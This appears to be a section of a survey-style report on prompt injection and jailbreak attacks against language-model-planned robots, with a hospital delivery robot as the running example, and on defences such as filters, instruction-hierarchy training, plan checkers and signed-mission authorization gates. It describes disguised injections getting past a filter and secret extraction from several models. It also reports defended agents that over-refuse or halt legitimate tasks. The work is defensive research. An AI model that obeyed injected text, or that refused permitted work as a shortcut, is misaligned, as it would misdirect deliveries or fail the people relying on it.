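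An operator who found the cause might not publish it, since the report could embarrass the hospital or the manufacturer. As an illustration, if 20 attacks had taken place and each had a 5% chance of being both recognised and made public, the probability of no public reports would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

The past may also be a poor guide because robots that plan in language are still new. An attacker who wants money or data can find many more software agents than delivery robots, but that could change as robots become more common.

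### Twelve boundaries an attacker can cross

Because incident data is lacking, surveys of published research are the broadest evidence available. The Wuhan University survey by Liu and colleagues covers 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to 15 August 2026. It classifies an attack by the first trust boundary it crosses, which is the earliest point where the attacker makes information in the system untrustworthy. A false sign therefore counts as an attack through the scene, even though the damage appears in the robot's plan and then its movement. If the attacker distorts the camera signal instead, the first boundary is the sensor.

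| Boundary | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Model, training data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User's instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Context, memory and retrieved information | 2 | 2 |
| Signs and other meaningful objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Cameras, microphones and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| World state, such as maps, positions and feedback | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
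| Goals and task plans | 17 | 22 |
| Actions, code, tools and skills | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware, networks and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Execution and availability | 5 | 18 |

The attack column adds up to 149 rather than 58 because the table also counts boundaries that an attack crosses after the first. For example, RoboPAIR, the jailbreak used on a robot dog, appears under the user's instructions, task plans and actions. The 29 attack records for actions therefore include attacks that began at other boundaries, and the table doesn't show how often each boundary was crossed first.

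Few records cover memory, and those few cover it only partly. One of the two attack records concerns poisoned examples placed in a model's prompt, and the other, injection through several kinds of input at once. Neither is described as an attack on memories that a robot keeps between sessions. The two defence records are a system that protects mobile robots through secure prompts and state checks, and the separate model calls that Nagaraja and colleagues tried in their kitchen. As described, neither defence removes a false memory that the robot has already stored.

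Some of the gap comes from how the survey classifies papers. BALD planted records in a robot's knowledge base, but the survey lists it under supply chain, user's instructions and world state. *AgentPoison*, which attacked the memory of a driving agent, isn't listed. Research on memory in software agents is also outside the survey's scope, although it provides most of what is known about how agents store, retrieve and obey false records.

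Middleware has 6 attack records but only 2 defence records, the lowest ratio of defences to attacks in the table. Communication between robots has 4 of each. Both boundaries mattered after the first step at GEEKCon, where the attackers gained control of one robot's operating system and used it to reach another.

Defences are concentrated near the end of the control loop, with 46 records for actions and 18 for execution. Liu and colleagues think this is because engineers prefer a final barrier when they can't fully trust the model. They warn that such a barrier may detect an immediately dangerous action but miss a poisoned memory or a false map. For example, it could allow a delivery to Station 103 because the delivery itself is safe.

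The number of defences in the survey also overstates how many have been tested against an attack. Of its 61 defence records, 22 come from adjacent areas, compared with 3 of its 58 attack records. The defences include tools that detect whether a robot has dropped an object or help it avoid collisions. These tools may limit the harm from an attack, but their inclusion doesn't mean that anyone tested them against injected text.

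### How other surveys divide the same attacks

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, review more than 500 papers and sort them by what the robot can do into five layers: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and "agentic systems". The last layer adds persistent memory, tools and the robot's ability to change itself. They argue that each new capability brings new risks and that a failure in an inner layer can spread outwards.

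Li and colleagues count 500 papers, compared with 119 records in the Wuhan survey, partly because they include research on ordinary vision and language models that seems relevant to robots. The difference therefore doesn't show how much of the field the Wuhan survey missed.

The two surveys also differ in how much prominence they give memory. The Wuhan survey puts it in the same category as retrieved documents and tool replies. Li and colleagues list memory poisoning as a separate threat, alongside tool misuse and the leakage of private memories. But their summary of threats has no separate entry for prompt injection, so an attack using a hostile sign would have to go under another heading, such as jailbreaks of the planner.

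Huang and colleagues' survey of trust in LLM-controlled robots sorts attacks into jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection, and excludes attacks on low-level perception and motor control. Many of the 29 records on sensors in the Wuhan survey would fall outside that scope. A reader could conclude from the Wuhan survey that sensors are the main weakness of robots, but might hardly encounter them in the survey by Huang and colleagues.

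A fourth scheme, in *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), divides the robot's engineering into four layers: physical interaction, system and middleware, algorithms and decisions, and cloud services and data. It describes the DARKNAVY attack well, since the spoken sentence entered through the decision layer and gave the attackers control of the system layer. It is less useful for comparing a poisoned memory with a poisoned plan, because both would probably belong to the decision layer.

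The surveys agree that attacks cross from one part of a robot to another. The Wuhan survey's first boundary is the most useful starting point for tracing a particular attack, because it marks the earliest point where a defender could have intervened. It is harder to apply when an attack lasts for weeks. If a robot reads a false notice on Monday and recalls it on Friday, the notice is still the first boundary, even though by Friday the defender can only stop the attack in the robot's memory.

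### Why paper counts do not measure risk

The number of papers on a type of attack does not measure its risk, which depends on how many robots are exposed to it, how often attackers try it, how often they succeed and how much harm follows. Liu and colleagues make this point about their own figures, and suggest that sensors and actions attract research partly because VLAs are popular and partly because experiments on images and movements are relatively easy to score.

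Testing an attack on a robot's memory takes more work than testing a patch that changes one camera image. The memory experiment requires a robot that stores information, a series of later tasks and a way to trace a mistake back to its source, while the patch gives a measurable result immediately. Patch experiments could therefore produce more papers even if memory attacks did more damage in hospitals.

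The number of papers also varies with research trends and over time. Of the 58 attack records, 51 date from 2025 or 2026. A group can add five records by publishing five variants of one attack, without making any robot less safe. A flaw in a widely sold robot might expose thousands of machines but add at most one record.

The survey's records of physical tests need checking. It lists Steinberg and Gal's false safety warnings as tested in simulation and with a real robot or audio, but their experiment used neither a robot nor sound. It also lists Samarakoon and colleagues' test, which placed paper notes on a sorting table, as a real-robot test. The workspace was real, but the robot arm never moved. Counting the entries marked "real robot" would therefore exaggerate how much researchers know about physical consequences.

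The counts are more useful for choosing what to study next than for estimating how likely each attack is. Having only two records of attacks on context and memory is a reason to run more experiments, especially since robots such as Thea already keep what they learn. A hospital can't conclude from the counts that a poisoned memory is less likely than a sign with hostile instructions.

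## Tests of filters, injection-resistant models and plan checkers

Three defences can stop a robot from acting on a false notice about Station 103. A filter can block the text before the planner reads it, the planner can decline to follow it, and a separate checker can reject the resulting plan before the robot moves. Researchers have tested each defence, but on different systems and against different attacks, so the success rates don't show which one is best.

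### A filter in front of the planner

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tried to divert a simulated wheeled robot from zone A to zone B, and also built a two-stage filter to protect the robot. In the first stage, ordinary code blocks any message that names both zones, sends messages with other suspicious words or formats to the second stage, and passes the rest straight to the planner. In the second stage, a small language model labels each message safe or malicious. If this stage fails for any reason, the filter blocks the message.

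The filter reduced the average success rate of the three types of injected command across the five models from 83.5% to zero. It also let through all 20 harmless commands in a preliminary test, but 20 commands are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 14%.

Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised versions of the attack, 30 times each. Five versions got past the filter. The planner didn't act on three of them, but the other two sent the robot to zone B in 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%). Dorzhiev warns designers not to count on the planner to stop attacks that the filter misses.

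Every attack that succeeded had passed the first stage as clean, so it never reached the second stage, a judge model that might have interpreted the disguised text correctly. In practice, the robot's security depended on the first stage's list of patterns. Sending every message to the judge would close this gap, but it would add a model call for each piece of text, and an attacker can try to inject the judge too. The judge was the same 8-billion-parameter Llama that followed two of the three injection formats in every run when it controlled the robot.

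Much of the filter's success against disguised attacks came from the rule against naming both zones. In an earlier evaluation with a simplified first stage, 52.6% of disguised attacks succeeded, and Dorzhiev credits the rule with blocking one category that had always worked before. The rule suits a robot whose legitimate orders each name one place. All 20 harmless commands in the test did, so it couldn't show how the rule would perform in a hospital, where an order to carry medicine from the pharmacy desk to Station 101 names two places and a wall directory may name thirty.

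This filter inspects messages from the camera and the microphone, but not the description of the range readings, which goes into the system prompt. Inspecting that description would probably not help much, because a false reading, like a false door report, contains no instruction for the filter to detect. Filters on what a robot stores in memory have the same difficulty with plausible false facts. Giving each robot in a team its own model call limits how far hostile text spreads but doesn't identify the text as hostile.

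### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Developers also try to make the planner itself resist injected instructions. One common method is to train the model on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages highest, followed by instructions from the application's developer, the user's requests and finally text from tools. The hierarchy determines which instruction prevails when two sources conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following, which is the ability to carry out a given instruction.

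Developers teach the ranking by generating conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and training the model to follow the higher-ranked source. The first such method, from 2024, trained GPT-3.5 on three levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to five levels and treats a violation near the top as more serious than one near the bottom.

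The hierarchy solves part of the delivery robot's problem. The operator asked for Station 101 and outranks a notice on the wall, so the planner should reject the instruction to use Station 103. The claim that Station 101 has closed is harder to handle, because it contradicts no instruction and the planner must decide whether to believe it. A strict ranking would also put the user's request above a genuine "Do Not Enter" sign.

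In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini this way, generating new adversarial examples during training. They warn that a model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of ability. The trained model also reached the ceiling of an internal OpenAI test of injections against agents.

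That internal test is static, meaning it uses a fixed set of attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) cautions that a model trained on known attacks may not resist unfamiliar ones, even in the same scenario. Adaptive attackers, who adjust their methods to a particular defence, have defeated many published defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 of these in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), with success rates above 90% against most of them.

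Training a model to resist injection can also make it less useful. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with earlier methods sometimes stopped partway through a legitimate task. In one case, a user wanted a password changed, and the agent could get the verification code through its tools. The original model used the code and finished the task. The trained model asked the user for the code, despite an instruction to complete the task without help. Dhouib and colleagues think the training taught models to reject hostile directions in tool results but gave them little incentive to follow legitimate ones.

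This could be a bigger problem for a robot than for a software agent. Thea's planner uses the reasons given in failed tool calls to recover from them. A planner trained to distrust such guidance might not recover, and might leave the bottle on the table.

RAISED tries to avoid the problem by training a copy of the model to behave, when it reads an injected tool result, as the original behaves without the injection. For each recorded task, the training minimises

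Σ_i D_KL(q_i ∥ p_θ(· | h′_i))

where i counts the tokens the model wrote, q_i holds the original model's probabilities for the next token after a clean history, p_θ holds the copy's probabilities, and h′_i is the history with or without the injected text. D_KL measures how far the copy's probabilities depart from the original's. Many of the training tasks require the agent to act on legitimate guidance from a tool, so ignoring all tool results is no longer a successful shortcut.

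On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks on Gemma-4-12B succeeded in 39.5% of episodes before this training and 1.0% after it. The model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by one percentage point, compared with seven points for SecAlign++, an earlier method that gave the same resistance. These attacks were also static, and the agents operated software rather than robots.

### Recent models under attack

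*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets embedded in each one, revising its attempts over hundreds of rounds based on the model's responses. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with their default safety settings, leaked every secret. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did so within 10 rounds, while Claude took longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since this April 2026 test, and those may do better.

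The automated attacker trying to extract a secret in a long exchange saw each reply and could try again at once, whereas someone who tapes a notice to a wall to mislead a robot may never learn what the robot did. But that person may be able to practise on the same model beforehand, as CHAI does, so the lack of feedback offers limited protection.

Liu and colleagues measured resistance more directly in planners that control robots, as part of their experiments with false state records. GPT-5.6-luna's resistance to plain commands varied greatly between simulated settings with different planning software and tasks, so a single resistance score for a model is a poor predictor of its behavior in a particular robot.

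Tests of the hierarchy can also leave out how the model chooses its actions, which matters most for a robot. *IH-Benchmark* points out that IHEval, an existing test that covers tool outputs, supplies prewritten tool calls and results instead of letting the model choose its own actions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends tests that include images, tool use and combinations of attacks, all of which a delivery robot could encounter on one trip.

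### A small failure rate over many readings

A planner that follows one hostile notice in a hundred sounds fairly safe, but a robot may read the same notice many times. If the planner follows the notice with probability p at each reading, and the readings are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n readings is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose that the robot passes a hostile notice on 20 deliveries a day, five days a week, and reads it once each time.

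| Failure rate per reading | After a day (20 readings) | After a week (100 readings) | After 50 weeks (5,000 readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 39% |

The 1% row matches the attack success rate that RAISED achieved on AgentDojo. Thea takes new camera images before every decision, so a robot like it might read the notice several times on one trip. Its risk would then grow faster than the table shows.

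Real readings aren't fully independent, though. In Dorzhiev's tests, a model given the same words usually gave the same answer, so a notice that fails to fool a robot the first time may well keep failing. In the extreme case, if a defence has a 1% failure rate, one notice in a hundred would get past it every time and the rest never would. The risk would then grow with the number of different notices, not the number of trips. A robot in a corridor is probably somewhere between this extreme and full independence, because the angle, the light and the task change from one pass to the next.

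In the test with the adaptive attacker, one of the nine defensive set-ups leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. It used ordinary code to check the model's answers before releasing them. This presumably worked because the designers knew exactly what the code had to keep secret. A robot's designer can also check the planner's proposed actions, but must first define what counts as a bad plan.

### Rules grounded in the scene

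*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan checker called RoboGuard. The designer gives it a few general rules in plain language and a description of the robot's functions. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot works, a separate language model uses the robot's current map of places, objects and routes to turn each rule into precise constraints for that scene. For example, if the map shows a person in a region, a constraint can forbid the robot to drive there. This model never receives the user's messages, so a jailbreak can't reach it directly.

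The constraints use linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen, what must never happen and in what order. RoboGuard joins them into one formula,

φ_safe = φ(1) ∧ φ(2) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)

where φ(i) is the constraint from rule i and ∧ means "and". It converts φ_safe into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states, and feeds in the planned actions one by one. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies φ_safe. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the outcome satisfies φ_safe whatever the planner proposed. The proof can't guarantee that φ_safe itself is right, because a language model wrote it. In the failures they examined, that model had missed a constraint, for example by not recognising that a hammer can be a weapon.

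RoboGuard was tested against users who tried to make a robot do harm in seven ways, such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting someone. Each attack method had 210 trials, which covered the seven harmful requests in ten wordings each and three kinds of simulated environment.

| Attack | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
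| Request inside a jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks in either setting, though there were only ten. When the researchers stopped RoboGuard's language model from reasoning step by step, RoboPAIR's success rate in one group of simulated environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

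These attackers were users, so the rates don't show how RoboGuard would handle attacks through a notice or a tool result. Changing the map may be an easier way to attack, since Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures. Dorzhiev describes a similar weakness in monitors that allow a wheel command only if the planner endorsed it. False range readings cause the planner itself to issue the wrong command, so such a monitor approves it and the command appears justified in the log.

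### Handwritten rules and a memory of earlier steps

With *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), people write the constraints themselves as short programs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. One rule for a household robot runs whenever the robot is about to pour something. It checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant, and stops the robot if it isn't. Other rules can ask the user, substitute a fixed action or make the model reconsider.

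Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec's rules by giving an embodied agent dangerous instructions in ten categories, from fire to property damage. Without the rules, the agent carried out none of the instructions in one category and up to 79% in the others. With the rules, it carried out none in any category, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards, so the result shows that AgentSpec can express and enforce such rules, but not that people would think of them all in advance.

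They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the embodied agent after seeing 25 of 250 dangerous cases. Precision, the share of flagged cases that were truly dangerous, was 95.56%. Recall, the share of dangerous cases that the rules flagged, was 70.96%, so the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. (A table in the paper gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which doesn't fit that recall.)

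A rule that checks one action at a time may miss a danger that builds up over several. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, carries the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Their checker, also called PROTEA, first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the scene description. A language model then judges each action in light of the earlier ones. If the action seems safe, a second model call updates the record of the scene, so the bleach in the cup is still on record when the robot comes to serve coffee. If the action seems malicious, the robot halts.

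Altaweel and colleagues took 750 household plans from the VirtualHome simulator and made malicious versions by inserting harmful behaviour, sometimes spreading it among ordinary steps. They compared PROTEA with a single model call that judged the whole plan at once. The table gives the results for three of the six models used as judges.

| Judge | Precision, single call | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, single call | Recall, PROTEA |
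|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

With these judges, checking step by step caught hardly any more attacks and caused more false alarms, such as objections to a robot approaching a bin or throwing away a clean towel. PROTEA was more useful with the other three judges, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4, which had caught only 51–79% of malicious plans in a single call. Designers therefore can't assume that a more elaborate checker is better without testing it with the model that will do the judging.

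### A safe trip to the wrong station

RoboGuard would probably approve the delivery to Station 103. The route follows a public corridor, endangers nobody and enters no private room, so it breaks none of the three rules. RoboGuard might do better against the false report of a locked door, because the detour leads through a private office. It might also do better against the lift skill whose description requires a video recording.

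PROTEA would probably not notice the wrong station either. In the published algorithm, its judge receives the current action, the valid actions, the state of the scene and the earlier steps, but not the user's request. RoboGuard keeps the user's messages from its rule-writing model to protect that model from jailbreaks. Neither design can therefore compare Station 103 with the station the operator asked for. The loss of important items, such as keys or a phone, was already the hardest type of harm for PROTEA's judges to recognise, and a package of medicine on the wrong counter looks less harmful than a phone in a bin.

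An AgentSpec check can read the user's request as well as the task history, so a designer could write a rule that compares each destination with the request before the robot sets off and consults the operator if they differ. This rule would check whether the trip was authorized rather than whether it was safe, but AgentSpec's test of an embodied agent covered only physical hazards.

All three checkers also need named actions to examine, and a VLA doesn't produce a readable plan that lists them. A designer can still check the instruction that the VLA receives, limit the arm's speed and reach, and inspect the result. If the VLA runs inside a tool, as it may in Thea's pick_up, a checker can approve the call but can't examine how the arm will carry it out. If a misleading label made the VLA take the wrong bottle, the approved plan would still be correct, and only inspecting the bottle would reveal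 the mistake.

### False alarms and delay

PROTEA's precision would be much lower in a hospital than in the test, because nearly all of a hospital robot's plans would be harmless. If half the plans in the test were malicious, an assumption made here for illustration, Grok-3-mini's figures would mean that PROTEA flagged about 43% of harmless plans and the single call about 7%. At those rates, in a hospital where one plan in 1,000 was malicious, PROTEA would raise roughly 427 false alarms for each malicious plan and the single call about 73. Staff would tire of checking either number of alarms as quickly as they would tire of constant requests for approval.

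The checkers also take different amounts of time. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec's rules add only milliseconds. RoboGuard makes one model call per check and uses about 4,300 tokens. PROTEA makes up to two calls per action, which would add up to 26 calls to the 13 turns in which Thea fetched a drink. At one second per call, the user would wait up to 26 seconds longer. A robot that writes its whole plan in advance can run these checks before it sets off. Thea would have to run them between movements because it chooses one action at a time.

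Defences for software agents have the same drawbacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences, and none combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Some that monitored or restricted the agent's actions made it up to three times as expensive to run, and some refused complex tasks early. They also found that many defences score well on existing benchmarks because they suppress information from the environment, which the benchmark tasks rarely require. A robot needs that information because it may have to see whether a door is open before it can choose a route.

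### When stopping is what the attacker wants

Most of these defences respond to a suspected attack by blocking or stopping something, which may be all the attacker wants. If a robot halts whenever it reads hostile text, an attacker can stop it from delivering medicine with a crude notice that every filter recognises. In Dorzhiev's experiment, the same message contained the order to go to zone A and the attacker's command to go to zone B. When the filter blocked the message, it presumably discarded the order too, so a 0% attack success rate doesn't mean that the robot did its job.

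None of the 41 defence papers reviewed by Wang and colleagues protects availability, the ability of the agent to keep working. For a robot, stopping can also be dangerous. A drone can't stop in mid-air for long, and a robot that stops in a doorway could block an emergency exit, which was one of the harmful behaviours in the RoboGuard tests.

The robot would do better to report the notice to the operator and continue to Station 101. If the station really has closed, the robot will find that out when it arrives, and the only loss is a wasted trip. It shouldn't do the same with a sign warning of a chemical spill ahead, because checking the warning could mean driving through the spill. There the robot should stop short of the marked area and call someone, even though an attacker could have put up the sign.

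## Designs that stop untrusted data from granting authority

Some designs fix in advance what each source of information may change, whereas filters, trained models and plan checkers depend on detecting text or actions that look wrong. A robot with these fixed limits could read the notice about Station 103, and even treat it as true, without gaining permission to take the package there.

### CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

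Three such designs, all from 2025, were made for agents that operate software.

In CaMeL, a planner model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a program containing every tool call the task needs. A trusted interpreter then runs the program. When a step depends on untrusted text, such as a client's address in an email, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns an answer. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program is already written, but it could make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The interpreter therefore tags each value with its origin and permitted uses, and checks the tags against a policy before each call.

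FIDES labels data by trust and by confidentiality. Anything the agent derives from several sources is only as trusted as the least trusted of them. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a tool call goes ahead only if the decision to make it rests on trusted input. An agent could therefore summarise a stranger's email but couldn't send money based on it.

Progent uses a policy to restrict which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. For example, the policy may let the agent send email only to addresses inside the company. Progent blocks every call outside the policy, whatever the model has read.

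CaMeL protects the sequence of tool calls, FIDES protects the decision to make a privileged call, and Progent limits which tool calls are allowed, but none of them guarantees that the agent's information is true.

### What a formal proof covers

Dongol's paper examines what such designs can guarantee if the model behaves as badly as possible. The classical standard is noninterference, under which nothing the attacker sees may depend on the user's secrets. Useful agents often fail to meet it. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant discloses private data because the user wants it to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting.

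Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. Take two runs, tr₁ and tr₂, with different secrets σ₁ and σ₂. The pair of secrets leaks if

Act(tr₁) = Act(tr₂) and Obs(tr₁) ≠ Obs(tr₂)

where Act is what the attacker sent and Obs is what the attacker saw. In other words, the attacker did the same thing both times and could tell the secrets apart. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every pair of secrets that the agent leaks, perhaps in response to a different message. The calendar assistant passes when an injection asks for the calendar, since an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it too. It fails if it also holds a password reset code and an injection gets that code into the reply.

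The main theorem shows that any plan is relatively secure if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. If the monitor withdraws the tools one step later, the injected call can go through before they are withdrawn. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the whole theory of about 31,600 lines.

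The theorem doesn't show that the agent can still do its job, since a monitor that refused every call would satisfy it. In a small model of an agent with CaMeL-style tags, Dongol proved security for every behaviour of the quarantined model, but only because the monitor refused even the honest reply. In another model, the program sent the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers were public, so every message passed the tag check, but the choice between them revealed private data. The paper leaves CaMeL's stricter mode, which is designed to close this channel, for later work.

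For a robot, the paper's exclusions matter more than its theorem. Relative security is about leaks, and the paper excludes attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything. For example, an attack could send medicine to Station 103, the wrong counter, without the attacker learning any secret. A robot could therefore meet the criterion and still misdirect every package.

The paper also excludes poisoned tool descriptions. It excludes agents whose model chooses every call, as Thea's does, because they have no fixed plan to serve as a reference. Its theorems assume that a new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content, but long-term memory is meant to carry information across sessions.

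### The cost in completed tasks

In their survey of software agents, Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of 41 defences could not, without human help, support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it finds. They put CaMeL in this group because it keeps environmental data away from the planner. They judged that FIDES and Progent could support such tasks.

They then tested Progent, but not CaMeL or FIDES, on AgentPI, a benchmark of these tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the goal of each attack and how Progent performed.

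| What the user asked for | What the attacker's text did | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Call a particular tool | Switched to another tool | Near zero |
| Copy a detail from a result into the next call | Changed the detail | Still high |
| Choose a branch according to a result | Faked the result | Still high |
| Calculate something from a result | Distorted the calculation | Still high |
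| Follow the instructions in a named document | Added a hostile instruction | Near zero |

Progent could detect calls to a forbidden tool, but not calls to a permitted tool made for a false reason. Wang and colleagues report no significant improvement on the three middle rows. Elsewhere, though, they seem to report that the attacks on reasoning had success rates over 70% without defences and under 50% with them, so the improvement may have been larger than they suggest.

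Even without an attack, Progent's utility score fell below 0.3, on a scale where 1 means that the agent completed every task. It used only 79% of the normal time because it often refused early. This result comes from one older model, and a better policy might block less legitimate work. Still, it shows that strict limits can protect an agent partly by stopping it from working, which would be a bad tradeoff for a hospital waiting for medicine.

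### A plan written before the robot looks

A CaMeL-style planner could write the whole delivery plan before the robot moved: drive to the pharmacy desk, pick up the package, drive to Station 101 and put the package on the counter. The notice about Station 103 could not then add a stop, which would be a real improvement for routine jobs.

This approach is difficult because the program has to anticipate what the robot will find. When Thea's user asked for water and the pantry had none, the robot asked what to bring instead, and a program could include that branch in advance. A skill could handle the small corrections to the robot's position without involving the planner. But nobody can write a branch for every way that a grasp or a route might fail. After an unforeseen failure, the planner needs information from a camera or a tool about what went wrong. Its next plan then depends on that information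 as well as the user's request.

The theorem about withdrawing tools is even harder to apply. A software agent may complete several steps before it opens an untrusted email, but a robot receives untrusted camera input from the start. If an injection could make the robot misuse its driving tool, the monitor would have to withdraw that tool at the first camera frame, and the robot could not leave the pharmacy. The rule is practical for tools the job doesn't need, such as video recording, but the operator could just not grant those.

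Integrity labels have the same problem if a single label covers everything the planner has read. One camera image would make every later decision untrusted, including the decision to deliver to the right station. Labels on individual fields would be more useful. For instance, the destination could come only from the operator, while the speed could depend on the range sensor.

Separate labels also let a system distinguish reporting a fact from giving an order. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for coding agents in *CARI*. A test server has the authority to report its own failures, but not to make a programmer's agent change files on that programmer's computer. In their experiments, hostile instructions in such reports succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%) across five models.

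With GPT-5.4-mini, an attack with the same wording succeeded in 8.9% of trials when the text came from a static file, 35.6% when it came from a running log, and 93.3% when it arrived as feedback on the agent's own action. Robots like Thea depend on this kind of feedback.

Fu and colleagues suggest tying each piece of feedback to the authority of the component that produced it, but they didn't build this defence. On the delivery robot, the door-status tool could then report a locked door but couldn't authorize a route through a private office.

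### False facts, refusals and physical damage

Even with labels and fixed plans, an attacker can use a false fact to influence which permitted step the robot takes. Suppose the program includes a second public corridor in case the first is blocked. A false report of a blockage sends the robot the long way round, even though the program contained every call from the start. The ESTI experiments, in which planners adopted an attacker's goal because of false records, show how effective this kind of deception can be. A designer should therefore include a branch only if the operator would accept it even when an attacker had picked it. The operator might accept the second corridor, but probably not a different station.

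When a robot's call is refused, an attacker may be able to see the effect. For example, a robot that loses permission to continue halfway down a corridor stops there in plain view. Dongol's basic model does not cover this case because it assumes that a refused call changes nothing the attacker can see.

Because physical damage often can't be undone, the robot has to check that an action is authorized before taking it. But Liu and colleagues point out in their Wuhan survey that checks on a moving robot have little time to run. Each permission also has to be specific.

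In one of Dongol's examples, an agent may send one message, and an injection uses up that permission before the agent can send its planned reply. Similarly, a robot with a general permission to put down one package could use up that permission at the wrong counter. A permission limited to putting package P₁ down at Station 101 doesn't have this weakness.

Someone has to write permissions in that much detail, and a nurse who wants medicine delivered can't be expected to do so first. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 41 defences rely on users to express their intent, for example by writing policies or approving data transfers, and they question how well users can do this.

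### A signed mission and two gates

AuthGuard-R, the design by Chepuri and Srivastava, applies these ideas directly to robots. It generates a policy from each request and assumes that an attacker may control the planner completely. A delivery passes through five steps:

1. A compiler turns the operator's request into a structured mission, M. This lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits and an expiry time. A language model may suggest the entries, but ordinary code checks their format and the operator confirms them.
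2. The system signs the mission with the operator's cryptographic key, so any later alteration invalidates the signature.
3. The planner proposes an action. A normaliser converts it into fixed fields, such as its type, object, destination and speed, and keeps a record of the source behind each value. If an essential field is missing or ambiguous, the system rejects the action or asks for clarification.
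4. An authorization gate, made of ordinary deterministic code, checks the signature, the expiry time, the robot's identity and every field of the action.
5. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The controller moves the robot only if both gates accept.

The design also limits what each source may change.

| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change ordinary mission fields |
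| Authorized supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted state estimator | Update facts such as the robot's position |
| Camera text, nearby speech, retrieved documents | Describe the surroundings |
| Planner | Propose actions |

Memory has the same status as camera text. It may inform the planner but can't change the mission.

In the notation used earlier, where Π_M(s, t) holds the authorized actions and S marks the safe ones, the robot acts only when

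a ∈ Π_M(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1.

Suppose the planner has read the notice and, at 14:10, proposes to put package P₁ on the counter of Station 103. The counter is clear and the arm would move slowly, so S(s, a) = 1. The robot, package, action type and mission expiry all pass the authorization gate's checks, but the signed mission specifies Station 101 as the destination. One mismatch is enough to reject the action, so a ∉ Π_M(s, t) and the robot doesn't put the package down.

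An action can also be authorized but unsafe. If someone steps in front of the robot on its way to Station 101, driving forward is still authorized, but S(s, a) = 0, so the safety gate blocks the action.

The authorization gate can reject the destination without recognising the notice as an attack. It would reject the same destination if it had come from a poisoned memory, a false schedule or a skill learned from earlier detours. It would also reject the private office and the video recording, since the mission doesn't authorise either.

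The gate might still not stop a robot like Thea until it reached Station 103 and tried to put the package down. The robot makes short moves, and each might specify only a position in the public corridor, which the mission permits. The paper doesn't work through this case, but a designer could prevent it by requiring every move to state its final destination.

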